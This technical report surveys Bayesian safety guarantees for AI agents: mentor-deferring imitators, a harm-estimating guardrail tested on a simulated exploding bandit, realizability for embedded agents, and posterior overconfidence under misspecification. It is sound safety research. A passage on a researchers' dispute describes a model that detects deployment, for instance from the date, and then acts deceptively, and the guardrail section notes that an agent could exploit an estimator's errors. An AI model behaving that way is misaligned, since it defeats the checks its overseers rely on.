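A comment on the *Formal Solution* post describes a case in which any safe imitator would have to ask about 1/w times. Suppose there are N equally weighted models of a deterministic mentor, and N decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false models agree on the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, one false model disagrees with all the rest. The imitator always sees one model disagree with the N − 1 others and cannot tell when that model is the true one, so it has to ask at all N decisions.

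One of the imitator's designers agrees in reply, but considers the case unrealistic. The designer argues that early observations would each eliminate at least half of the false models that start with more weight than the true one, so at first the number of deferrals would depend only on the logarithm of 1/w. Afterward, the remaining rivals would be models that predict well but deliberately err at chosen moments, and the number of deferrals would depend on how much prior weight those models have compared with the true one. Another commenter sketches a rule for deterministic mentors under which the number of deferrals depends on the same ratio, plus a logarithmic term. The commenter who described the hard case sees a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, while the one who proposed the rule is more optimistic.

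### Delegation with a finite list of hypotheses

Kosoy's agent pursues reward, so it needs beliefs about its environment as well as its mentor. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward in each state, but not how actions change the state or how the mentor behaves. It has N hypotheses with equal prior weights, each pairing a model of the environment with a policy for the mentor. The true pair must be one of the N, so a single hypothesis must be right about both.

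In every hypothesis, the mentor must meet a condition that Kosoy calls ε-sanity. An ε-sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. These conditions require little skill, since a mentor that acts at random can meet them if there are no traps and every action leaves future options unchanged. Kosoy's earlier version required the mentor's most likely action to be optimal, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes as a rather strong condition.

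The agent divides time into intervals of T steps, without resetting the world between them. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it defers to the mentor if any hypothesis it still holds gives the mentor no chance of taking that action. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η.

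The guarantee relies on realizability at the check before each action. If the true pair is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, and the real mentor never enters a trap. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after discarding the true pair. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the probability of discarding it is at most about ηN. If the true pair was never on the list, an action that leads to a trap can pass the check even though the real mentor would avoid it.

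The number of deferrals is limited because each one is informative. When the agent defers instead of taking an intended action, hypotheses with at least η of the posterior weight assign zero probability to the mentor taking that action, while others with at least η of the weight assign it a probability above ε. Observing the mentor's next action therefore helps the agent distinguish between these hypotheses, and Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least proportional to ηε. The agent can gain at most ln N of information in expectation about which hypothesis is true, so the expected number of deferrals is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

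Kosoy then bounds the agent's regret, defined here as its shortfall from the best possible policy for the environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is a higher standard than matching the mentor, and the regret includes everything the agent loses if it enters a trap. With suitable choices of η and T, and γ close enough to 1, the regret is at most proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4), while the number of deferrals grows as (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 and the number of deferrals grows about tenfold.

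The regret bound also grows slightly faster than N^1.5, so including many hypotheses in the hope that one is true makes the guarantee much weaker. For N = 1,024, leaving aside a constant and some other factors, the bound drops below 1 only when the planning horizon exceeds about 10¹⁸ steps. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, since η and T depend on it.

### A guardrail that checks each action

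A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and block actions that seem too dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit C. It is hard to ensure that this estimate is at least as high as the true probability, which is unknown.

The guardrail uses a countable class of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything in the data, including the agent's actions, and for whether harm occurs. Uncertainty about what counts as harm is then part of the uncertainty about which theory is true. Designers do not have to define harm exactly, but they need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

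When one theory is right but it is not known which, averaging the theories' estimates can give a low probability of disaster even if the correct theory gives a high one. The highest estimate is never below the true probability, but it may come from an absurd theory. The guardrail therefore has to take account of how plausible each theory is.

The simpler result applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. If the true theory has positive prior weight and all the theories are distinct, its posterior weight tends to 1. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After some finite number of observations, the selected theory's harm probability is always at least as high as the true harm probability.

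This holds because once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, another theory can match or beat its product only by giving harm a higher probability. The result does not include a rate, so it provides no way to check whether the guardrail has seen enough data. Bengio and colleagues remark that when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the KL-closest theories.

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the guardrail uses the same kind of plausible set as the imitator, with theories in place of mentor-models. Let w(τ*) be the prior weight of the true theory τ*, and let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If

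α < δ w(τ*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any plausible theory gives. This holds for every action at every time. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9×10⁻⁵.

The proof uses the same martingale argument as before to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never drops below δ w(τ*). Bengio and colleagues show that this bound is essentially the best possible. Suppose the first observation has probability δ under the true theory but is certain under a rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterward. If the true theory starts with a small weight, that observation cuts its weight to about δ times the starting value, and no later evidence can restore it.

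The plausible set is hard to compute, so Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require it. They take the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability and divide it by δ w(τ*). In the example with 1,024 theories, that division multiplies the product by 20,480. A theory with a posterior weight of 0.01% that predicts harm with certainty is enough to raise the bound above 1, where it is useless.

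A small α can also help protect the records of harm from tampering. Suppose two theories make the same predictions, except that one is about actual harm and the other is about recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence favors either theory, so both probably remain plausible if α is small enough. If tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The copy of the true environment in the pessimistic agent's proof stays plausible for the same reason.

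### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated choice among ten slot machines, a type of problem known as a bandit. Each machine has a known list of ten features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features count toward the reward, and a machine's average reward is the number of those features it has. Individual rewards vary around that average, and if one exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favors machines with high expected reward, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

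Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with equal prior weight, and the true list is always among them. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten machines. The results cover 10,000 episodes.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail based on the plausible set rejected almost every action. The agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at higher values of the limit C. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averages the harm probability over the posterior. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold in this test, was about as restrictive as the plausible-set guardrail with a small α.

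The first step of an episode helps explain the caution. All 1,024 theories start with equal weight, so any α below 1/1,024, including any α small enough for the guarantee, makes all of them plausible. The guardrail must therefore evaluate every machine as if all its features added to the reward, which is the most dangerous possibility. If it rejects all ten machines, the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

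Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A designer therefore has to set the limit well below the acceptable risk for the whole episode.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest plausible estimate exceeded the true probability of harm. For larger α, it did so much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate. The overall rate was high because of less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. An α chosen because its estimates are usually high enough could therefore fail on the actions the guardrail is meant to stop.

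The guarantee requires a small α, but the experiment shows that a small α can block almost all of the agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. They also propose looking for bounds that need only partial theories, so that no single theory would have to be right about everything. A practical guardrail would estimate the probabilities with a neural network, whose errors the agent might learn to exploit.

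Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior instead of the true distribution, so their safety bound does not require the true distribution to be in the hypothesis class. But the bound does not show whether the posterior reflects the real dangers, which they treat as a separate question.

### What each result assumes

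In the table, w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which may be an environment, a mentor policy or a theory. The rows for Ebtekar and Cohen and for Cohen and Hutter cover only their safety theorems.

| Result | What must be in the class | Effect of a small w | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter, pessimistic agent | The true environment, and a copy of it that pays 0 after the event | Bound on failure grows as 1/w | The event takes limited computation to recognize |
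| Ebtekar and Cohen, Golden Handcuffs | All environments that a program can approximate from below; the true one need not be among them | None | The lowest reward in the prior, −L, is low enough for the event's complexity |
| Cohen and colleagues, imitator | The mentor's true policy | Bound on deferrals grows as 1/w⁴ if α is a fixed fraction of w | For results about events, nothing reacts to who chose an action |
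| Kosoy, delegating learner | The true environment and the mentor's true policy, paired in one hypothesis | Regret bound grows slightly faster than 1/w^1.5 | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; the mentor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Bengio and colleagues, independent data | The true theory of the data and of harm | Any positive w is enough, but there is no rate | Distinct theories; a fixed distribution |
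| Bengio and colleagues, dependent data | The true theory of the data and of harm | α must be below δw | The guardrail can compute the plausible set |

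## What realizability requires and whether a real environment can meet it

All but one of the results in the previous table require a true hypothesis with positive prior weight. Bayesian agents can predict well under weaker conditions, which a real environment would satisfy more easily, but most of the safety proofs do not hold under those conditions. Cohen and Hutter see little need to weaken the assumption, because they think a large enough hypothesis class would make it "innocuous". This view is harder to defend for an agent that runs on a real computer, is part of the world it models, and shares that world with similar agents.

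### From exact membership to approximate truth

Let ξ be the agent's overall prediction, the average of its hypotheses weighted by their priors. The strongest condition is that the true environment μ is one of those hypotheses, with w(μ) > 0. Most of the safety proofs need this condition because they track the posterior weight of μ, which requires μ to be a separate hypothesis.

A slightly weaker condition comes from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They say a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if those beliefs give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. For ξ, this means that some constant c > 0 satisfies ξ(x) ≥ c μ(x) for every finite sequence of observations x. If μ is in the class, c can be w(μ).

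But ξ can contain a grain of truth even when μ is not a separate hypothesis. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that somebody picked the fair coin or the loaded coin at random and will toss it forever. If the coin is fair, ξ gives every sequence at least half its true probability, and the agent predicts as well as if it had listed the two coins separately. A pessimistic agent would act differently, though, because it takes the worst case across hypotheses but averages within each one. With only the combined hypothesis, it would no longer plan for the worse of the two coins.

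The next condition, absolute continuity, requires only that ξ give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, including events that concern the whole infinite future. Under this condition, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 shows that opinions merge, meaning that the forecasts of ξ and μ for the entire future path become arbitrarily close, with probability 1 under the true process μ (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) adds that convergence this strong occurs only under absolute continuity.

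For an example without a grain of truth, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypothesis is that toss t lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(4t), which is 0.75 for the first toss and 0.625 for the second. The KL divergence summed over infinitely many tosses is ½ ln(π/2), or about 0.23, and a finite total is enough for absolute continuity. But the probability ξ assigns to n tails in a row is too low by a factor of about √(πn), which eventually exceeds any constant. The agent's forecasts still converge, but there is no constant like w(μ) to put into a safety bound, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence to replace it.

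A fourth condition requires prior weight near the truth. For every ε > 0, the hypotheses whose average KL divergence per step from μ is below ε must have positive total weight. Suppose the class contains every coin whose probability of heads is rational, while the true probability is the irrational number 1/√2. Rational numbers come arbitrarily close to 1/√2, so the agent's predictions for the next toss converge to the truth. Absolute continuity still fails, because the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/√2 with probability 1, and the agent gives that event probability 0. Ryabko shows that no predictor can satisfy absolute continuity for every possible coin, because there are uncountably many of them.

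Under this weaker condition, the agent's total excess log loss may grow without limit, but slowly compared with the number of steps. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, show this for Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k heads in n tosses. Whatever the coin's bias, the rule gives any sequence of n tosses at least 1/(n+1) of its true probability. Its excess loss is therefore at most ln(n+1), or about 13.8 after a million tosses.

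In the same paper, Ryabko and Hutter prove that however slowly that guaranteed fraction shrinks to zero, there are processes for which the predictor's errors on individual steps never converge to zero. Under mild limits on how fast the fraction shrinks, the predictor still becomes accurate on average, but that is not enough for safety, because a catastrophe can happen in a single step.

The weakest condition is approximate realizability with a fixed error ε, which requires some hypothesis with positive weight to have an average KL divergence of at most ε per step. The mentor who goes left 70% of the time meets this condition with ε = 0.028, because of the 80% model, but fails the fourth condition because no model in the class is closer. Under approximate realizability, the excess loss after n steps is at most εn + ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the close hypothesis. With ε = 0.028, the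 first term is about 28 after a thousand steps and keeps growing at the same rate.

A hypothesis can also be seriously wrong about a rare event even when ε is small. If a disaster has a true probability of one in a million per step and the hypothesis puts it at one in a billion, the error adds only about 6×10^-6 to the KL divergence.

The order is not perfectly strict, because the last two conditions apply to hypotheses one at a time. Suppose a fair coin flip on the first day determines whether a light will stay on or off forever. An agent that gives weight 1/2 to each of "always on" and "always off" predicts this process perfectly, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth, but each hypothesis on its own has infinite KL divergence from the process.

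### The argument that the assumption is harmless

Cohen and Hutter have in mind the class of all semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The argument is that the world follows computable laws and the class includes every computable environment with positive weight, so the true environment is in the class. This reasoning is valid, so any problem must be with the premises or with how weak the conclusion is.

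The first premise is about physics, and Ryabko calls it philosophical. *Embedded Agency* argues that a predictor does not need this premise, because the bound on its log loss relative to each hypothesis holds anyway. One can therefore read the prior as an assumption about which rival predictors exist. This argument works well for predictions, but the known optimality results for the actions of an agent using such a predictor assume realizability, as do most of the safety proofs, so those results still depend on what the world is like.

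The second premise fails for any agent that a computer can run. Given any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor rates less likely, given the digits so far. The predictor's log loss is then at least ln 2 on every digit, which is no better than assigning each digit probability 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Therefore, no computable predictor can cover every computable environment.

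Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when its class is very simple. Realizability is a mild assumption for the universal class, but nobody can run the agent with that class. If a designer chooses a class small enough to use, the world being computable no longer guarantees that the class contains the truth, so the designer has to argue that it does.

Ryabko still advises choosing a class large enough to contain the process that generates the data. Some weighted average of hypotheses in such a class predicts nearly as well as the best possible predictor, with an extra loss that grows only logarithmically. When the class does not contain the process, Bayesian mixtures can do much worse. Ryabko gives an uncountable class for which some predictor keeps up with the best member on any data, while every Bayesian mixture over the class can fall behind by a fixed amount per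 step.

Using a larger class is good advice for prediction, but it weakens a pessimistic agent's safety guarantee. More hypotheses leave less prior weight for the true one, and the universal argument shows only that this weight, w(μ), is positive. A small w(μ) does little harm to prediction, where only its logarithm matters, but it greatly weakens Cohen and Hutter's safety bound. The universal class therefore makes realizability easier to believe but much less useful for guaranteeing safety.

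### An agent inside its own world

An agent is usually modeled as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game. The player can be much more complicated than the game and affects it only through the controller. *Embedded Agency* instead considers an agent that is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent itself and leave no room for anything else. On this view, the agent cannot store even one fully detailed true hypothesis, let alone a large class of alternatives.

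A short description can generate a very large world, so an agent might be able to store the true laws of physics and the initial conditions. Realizability would then hold in a literal sense. But to apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the latest observation, and it could not simulate the universe to calculate it. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, which standard Bayesian reasoning does not account for. The safety proofs require the agent to compute posterior weights, at least approximately, so including the true hypothesis is not enough if the agent cannot evaluate it.

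Even an imitator, which models only its mentor, needs the mentor's exact policy to be among its hypotheses, and a human mentor is part of the world and responds to it.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with a universal prior, is an example of an agent outside its own hypothesis class. The environments in the class are semicomputable, but AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, as an agent might if it regarded itself as part of the world. The process that generates the combined record of actions and observations is then outside the class, even if the environment alone is very simple.

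In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the environment always repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the true observations, given its actions, tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI, which does not try to predict its own actions, learns the rule.

Wyeth and Hutter show this failure only for actions picked by an adversary, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. The universal prior's predictions do not quite add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them so that they do, it learns every deterministic computable environment, even with adversarial actions. Whether something similar holds for environments with chance events is an open question.

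### Environments that contain similar agents

So far, realizability has been unrealistic but not contradictory. It can become contradictory when the world responds to the agent's beliefs. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone wants to map the route of an unfinished road, but no map can be accurate because the builders will see it and build the road to prove it wrong.

Similar trouble arises whenever agents predict each other. Each player's environment consists of the game and the other players, so the class must contain the other players' strategies. If those players are Bayesian agents of the same kind, the class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is known as the grain of truth problem.

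*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategies does not work. Suppose player 1's best strategy is not in player 2's class. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and may therefore change player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's class. Adding that one changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the strategies that are optimal for agents whose beliefs are defined over it.

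Some small classes of strategies are fixed points. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recalls an example from Kalai and Lehrer that uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, or forever, but defects permanently once either player has defected. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, one of them is a best response. But the players must know the game, and few real opponents are this simple. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response but is uncountable, so no useful prior covers it.

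The problem also affects the cautious agents in this report, because the argument about the predictor and its least likely digit applies to classes with a time limit too. An agent that can predict everything computable within the limit must itself exceed the limit. A world that contains a second agent of the same design will therefore generally be outside the class, even if everything else in it is simple. The safety theorem in Golden Handcuffs still holds in such a world, but the usefulness guarantees no longer apply.

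### Reflective oracles and limit-computable solutions

The first general solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program will output "a" with probability above 1/2.

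A reflective oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other one. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program produces each output half the time and neither answer is wrong.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a large class with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player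 can gain by changing only their own strategy.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues need the stronger condition that the class contains the true environment itself. Their players use Thompson sampling, which means they sometimes sample a hypothesis from their posterior and act on it. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1.

These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. This is a considerable improvement on a purely hypothetical oracle, though it still doesn't let anyone run the agent with a known error.

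*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, including the agent and everyone else. The paper proves that a predictor called a Reflective Universal Inductor exists, which can reason consistently about universes whose agents use that same predictor. Its hypothesis class includes all computable universes, so an agent can be uncertain about its own actions and still have the truth among its hypotheses. The agent can also treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, for example, it can infer that the copy will probably make the same choice.

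These results show that realizability need not be contradictory in a world full of similar agents, but they do not answer the objection about size. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach but call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, and *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism of reflective oracles in general. The convergence theorems also do not guarantee safety, since an agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy them.

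### A dispute about practical use

Two alignment researchers disagreed in an online discussion about whether realizability could ever support a practical safety argument. One proposed training a model only on artificial environments drawn from a prior that favors short programs and limits their computation. If the real environment is like another draw from that prior, the model cannot tell training from deployment, so it cannot behave well in training and do harm only once deployed.

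The other researcher objected that any competitive system will need access to the real world, or at least to text from the internet. The system could then work out the date, or notice that somebody had factored a famous large number, and conclude that training was over. The researcher also argued that having a correct model in the class doesn't help much if training finds a deceptive one first.

The proponent replied that these doubts were really about realizability. In worst-case analysis, realizability means only that the class contains the true environment. In the proposal's Bayesian setting, the bounds depend on the prior probability of the true environment, and one can treat the real environment as a sample from the prior. The critic agreed that this was the difficulty but seriously questioned whether such an assumption could apply in practice.

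The proponent estimated that testing a model in n artificial environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, should reduce the average probability of failure to about 1/n. The proponent thought this would take a prohibitive amount of testing, but not an exponential amount. That is true of the average over the prior but, as with Suwandi's approximate predictor, the real environment may be an exception, with a probability of failure as high as 1/(n w(μ)), where w(μ) is its prior weight. If w(μ) is 2^-20, getting this bound below 1% takes about 100 million test environments. If the real environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, so that w(μ) is about 2^-1000, it takes about 10^303. The critic's doubts about practical use therefore seem right for this method of testing, even if the true environment is in the class.

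## Why Bayesian beliefs become overconfident when every hypothesis is false

When every hypothesis in the class is false, Bayes' rule still divides all of the agent's belief among them, so any weight that one poor hypothesis loses goes to others, which may fit almost as badly. Given enough data, the agent usually becomes nearly certain of one of these false hypotheses.

### The closest model wins, however poor it is

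Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution p, and compare two models, q₁ and q₂. Each observation x adds ln(q₁(x)/q₂(x)) to the log-odds of q₁ over q₂. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions approaches its expected value under p, which is

D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁).

The log-odds therefore grow by about this amount per observation, and the weight of the model with the larger KL divergence shrinks exponentially. The prior weights add only a constant to the log-odds. In a finite class, this argument applies to every pair of models, so only the models with the smallest KL divergence keep any weight in the long run.

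Berk (1966) proved a more general version in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) identifies this as the set of models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If a learner's actions affect its data, the closest model can depend on those actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyzes this case.

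For example, suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to two models of a fair coin, one in which heads has probability 0.4 and one in which it has probability 0.7. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.020 for the 0.4 model and 0.087 for the 0.7 model, so the expected log-odds in favor of the 0.4 model grow by 0.067 per flip. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are about 794 to 1, so the agent gives the 0.4 model about 99.9% of the weight and is nearly certain that the coin favors tails.

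Individual runs vary a lot. After 100 flips, the 0.7 model is ahead in about 14% of runs and has more than 99% of the weight in about 4%. After 1,000 flips, it is almost never ahead. Even if the 0.4 model started with a weight of one in a million, it would take only about 200 extra flips on average to catch up.

The agent's certainty depends on the gap between the two models' divergences from the truth, and hardly at all on how well the better model fits. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.95. Both fit a fair coin badly, but the gap between their divergences is 0.32 nats per flip. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the odds in favor of the 0.9 model are tens of trillions to one. The agent keeps predicting heads with probability 0.9, and its posterior weights look just like those of an agent that has identified the true model.

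### Near certainty about equally wrong models

In these examples, one model was better than the other. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study a fair coin with two equally wrong models, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The expected log-odds stay at zero, so one might hope the agent would stay undecided.

Suppose a Bayesian agent watches flips of a fair coin and gives even starting odds to two false models, which put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4. The odds do not stay near even. Each head moves the log-odds by 0.405 toward the 0.6 model, and each tail moves them by the same amount toward the 0.4 model. The log-odds follow a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips the standard deviation is about 41, and odds of several hundred billion to one in favor of one of the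 models are typical.

Yang and Zhu calculate how often the agent remains unsure, meaning that neither model has more than 99% of the weight. This happens in 27% of runs after 1,000 flips, 8.8% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. In the remaining runs, the agent is almost certain of one model, and each model is favored equally often.

The agent may also switch from one model to the other. If it favors the 0.4 model after 10,000 flips, there is about a one in four chance that it favors the 0.6 model after 20,000. With unlimited flips, it switches infinitely often. Berk had earlier given an example in which the posterior never settles down within the asymptotic carrier.

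More data makes this agent's predictions worse. Before the first flip, it gives each model half the weight and predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is the true probability. After 10,000 flips, it usually predicts heads with a probability very close to 0.4 or 0.6.

Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar overconfidence for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model, which is slightly better than the 0.6 model and will eventually get nearly all the weight. After 1,000 flips, the 0.6 model still has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of runs. The problem does not arise if both models are wrong in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

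Misspecification can slow learning even if one model is clearly better. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 flips, the 0.2 model is ahead in about 10% of runs, compared with about 0.002% if the true probability were 0.8.

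Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem in evolutionary biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to reconstruct the family trees of species from DNA, and most branches get a posterior probability of 100%, so biologists now commonly report only the exceptions. Some of the branches given 100% must be wrong, because different models of evolution can produce conflicting trees from the same data.

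To see how this could happen, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some sites change faster than others, then analyzed it with a model that gives every site the same rate. The true tree was still the least wrong hypothesis, but with four species and 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received more than 99% of the weight in 16.6% of simulations. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same kind of overconfidence in prominent applications from macroeconomics and neuroscience.

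### Credible intervals with the wrong width

Overconfidence can occur even when the models are not a short list with gaps between them. Many statistical models have a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as an unknown average. The posterior is then usually a bell curve that narrows as data accumulate, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of it. If the model is true, such an interval contains the true parameter in about 95% of large samples.

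Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that when the model is false, the posterior still centers on a good estimate of the KL-closest parameter, but its width can be badly wrong. The width depends on the noise that the model assumes, which may differ from the noise in the data.

One example is a model of measurements that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². With n measurements, the model's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample average, but the standard deviation of that average is σ/√n. Suppose σ is 3. With 100 measurements, the interval extends 0.196 each way, but the typical error is 0.3, so the interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. More measurements would not help, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate. If σ were 1/3 instead, the interval would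 be three times too wide and would almost always contain the true average.

In general, the variance of the posterior is about V⁻¹/n, where V measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the parameter moves away from its KL-closest value. The actual variance of the estimate is about

V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n,

which statisticians call the sandwich formula. D measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood really varies from one observation to the next. If the model is true, D equals V and the two variances agree. In the measurement example, V is 1 and D is σ². The direction of the error depends on the true distribution, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models with several layers of unknowns.

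Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution with the sandwich variance. In large samples, this generally leads to better decisions about the KL-closest parameter. But the corrected interval is still for that parameter, which may not be the quantity of interest. The correction also relies on a smooth range of parameters, so it cannot help an agent choosing between a 0.4 coin and a 0.6 coin.

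### A regression that easy data points ruin

Berk's result suggests that the agent ends up with the best model it has, but Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment shows that this can take a very long time, even with a standard statistical method and a good model in the class.

The experiment uses linear regression, which models a number y as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. There are 50 possible inputs, but only the first four matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The agent does not know this, so it considers models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, with a prior that favors small p. Every model assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same variance at every data point.

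That last assumption is false. A fair coin decides whether each data point is ordinary or easy. An ordinary point has random inputs and a noise variance of 1/20. At an easy point, all the inputs and y are exactly 0, with no noise. The easy points look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct regression line. The KL-closest model is also good, since it uses the right four inputs with the right coefficients. Its noise variance of 1/40 is the correct average over both kinds of point.

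Ordinary Bayes nevertheless did very badly, averaged over 30 runs. As data came in, the posterior moved toward models with more and more useless inputs. Until about 100 data points, Bayes had about three times the squared prediction error of the KL-closest model, and it also underestimated that error. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took far longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of possible inputs to 100.

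They then ran a comparison with no easy points and a constant noise variance of 1/40, so that the model was correct. Ordinary Bayes did very well, and going from 50 to 100 inputs made almost no difference. This is good evidence that misspecification caused the failure, since a large class did no harm when it contained the truth. On the data with easy points, SafeBayes, which reduces the influence of the data, did far better than ordinary Bayes.

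A simpler version of the experiment has one input, s, and uses its powers s, s², s³ and so on as the regression variables. The correct prediction is 0 everywhere. After 50 data points, the most probable model used about 50 powers, and its predicted curve was close to 0 at the easy points but wrong almost everywhere else.

### How a mixture of bad models can predict well

These results look inconsistent with the log-loss bound from the first section, under which the agent predicts nearly as well as the best model in its class even if every model is false. A similar bound holds for continuous parameters, as in this regression. For a single linear model with noise variance σ²,

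expected log loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²),

so a model whose log loss is close to the lowest possible should also have a squared error close to the lowest possible.

This is because the formula applies only to individual models, while the agent predicts with a weighted average of them, which can be much closer to the truth than any single model. The agent with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins started with equal weights, so its initial prediction of 0.5 was exactly right for a fair coin, although neither of its models was right.

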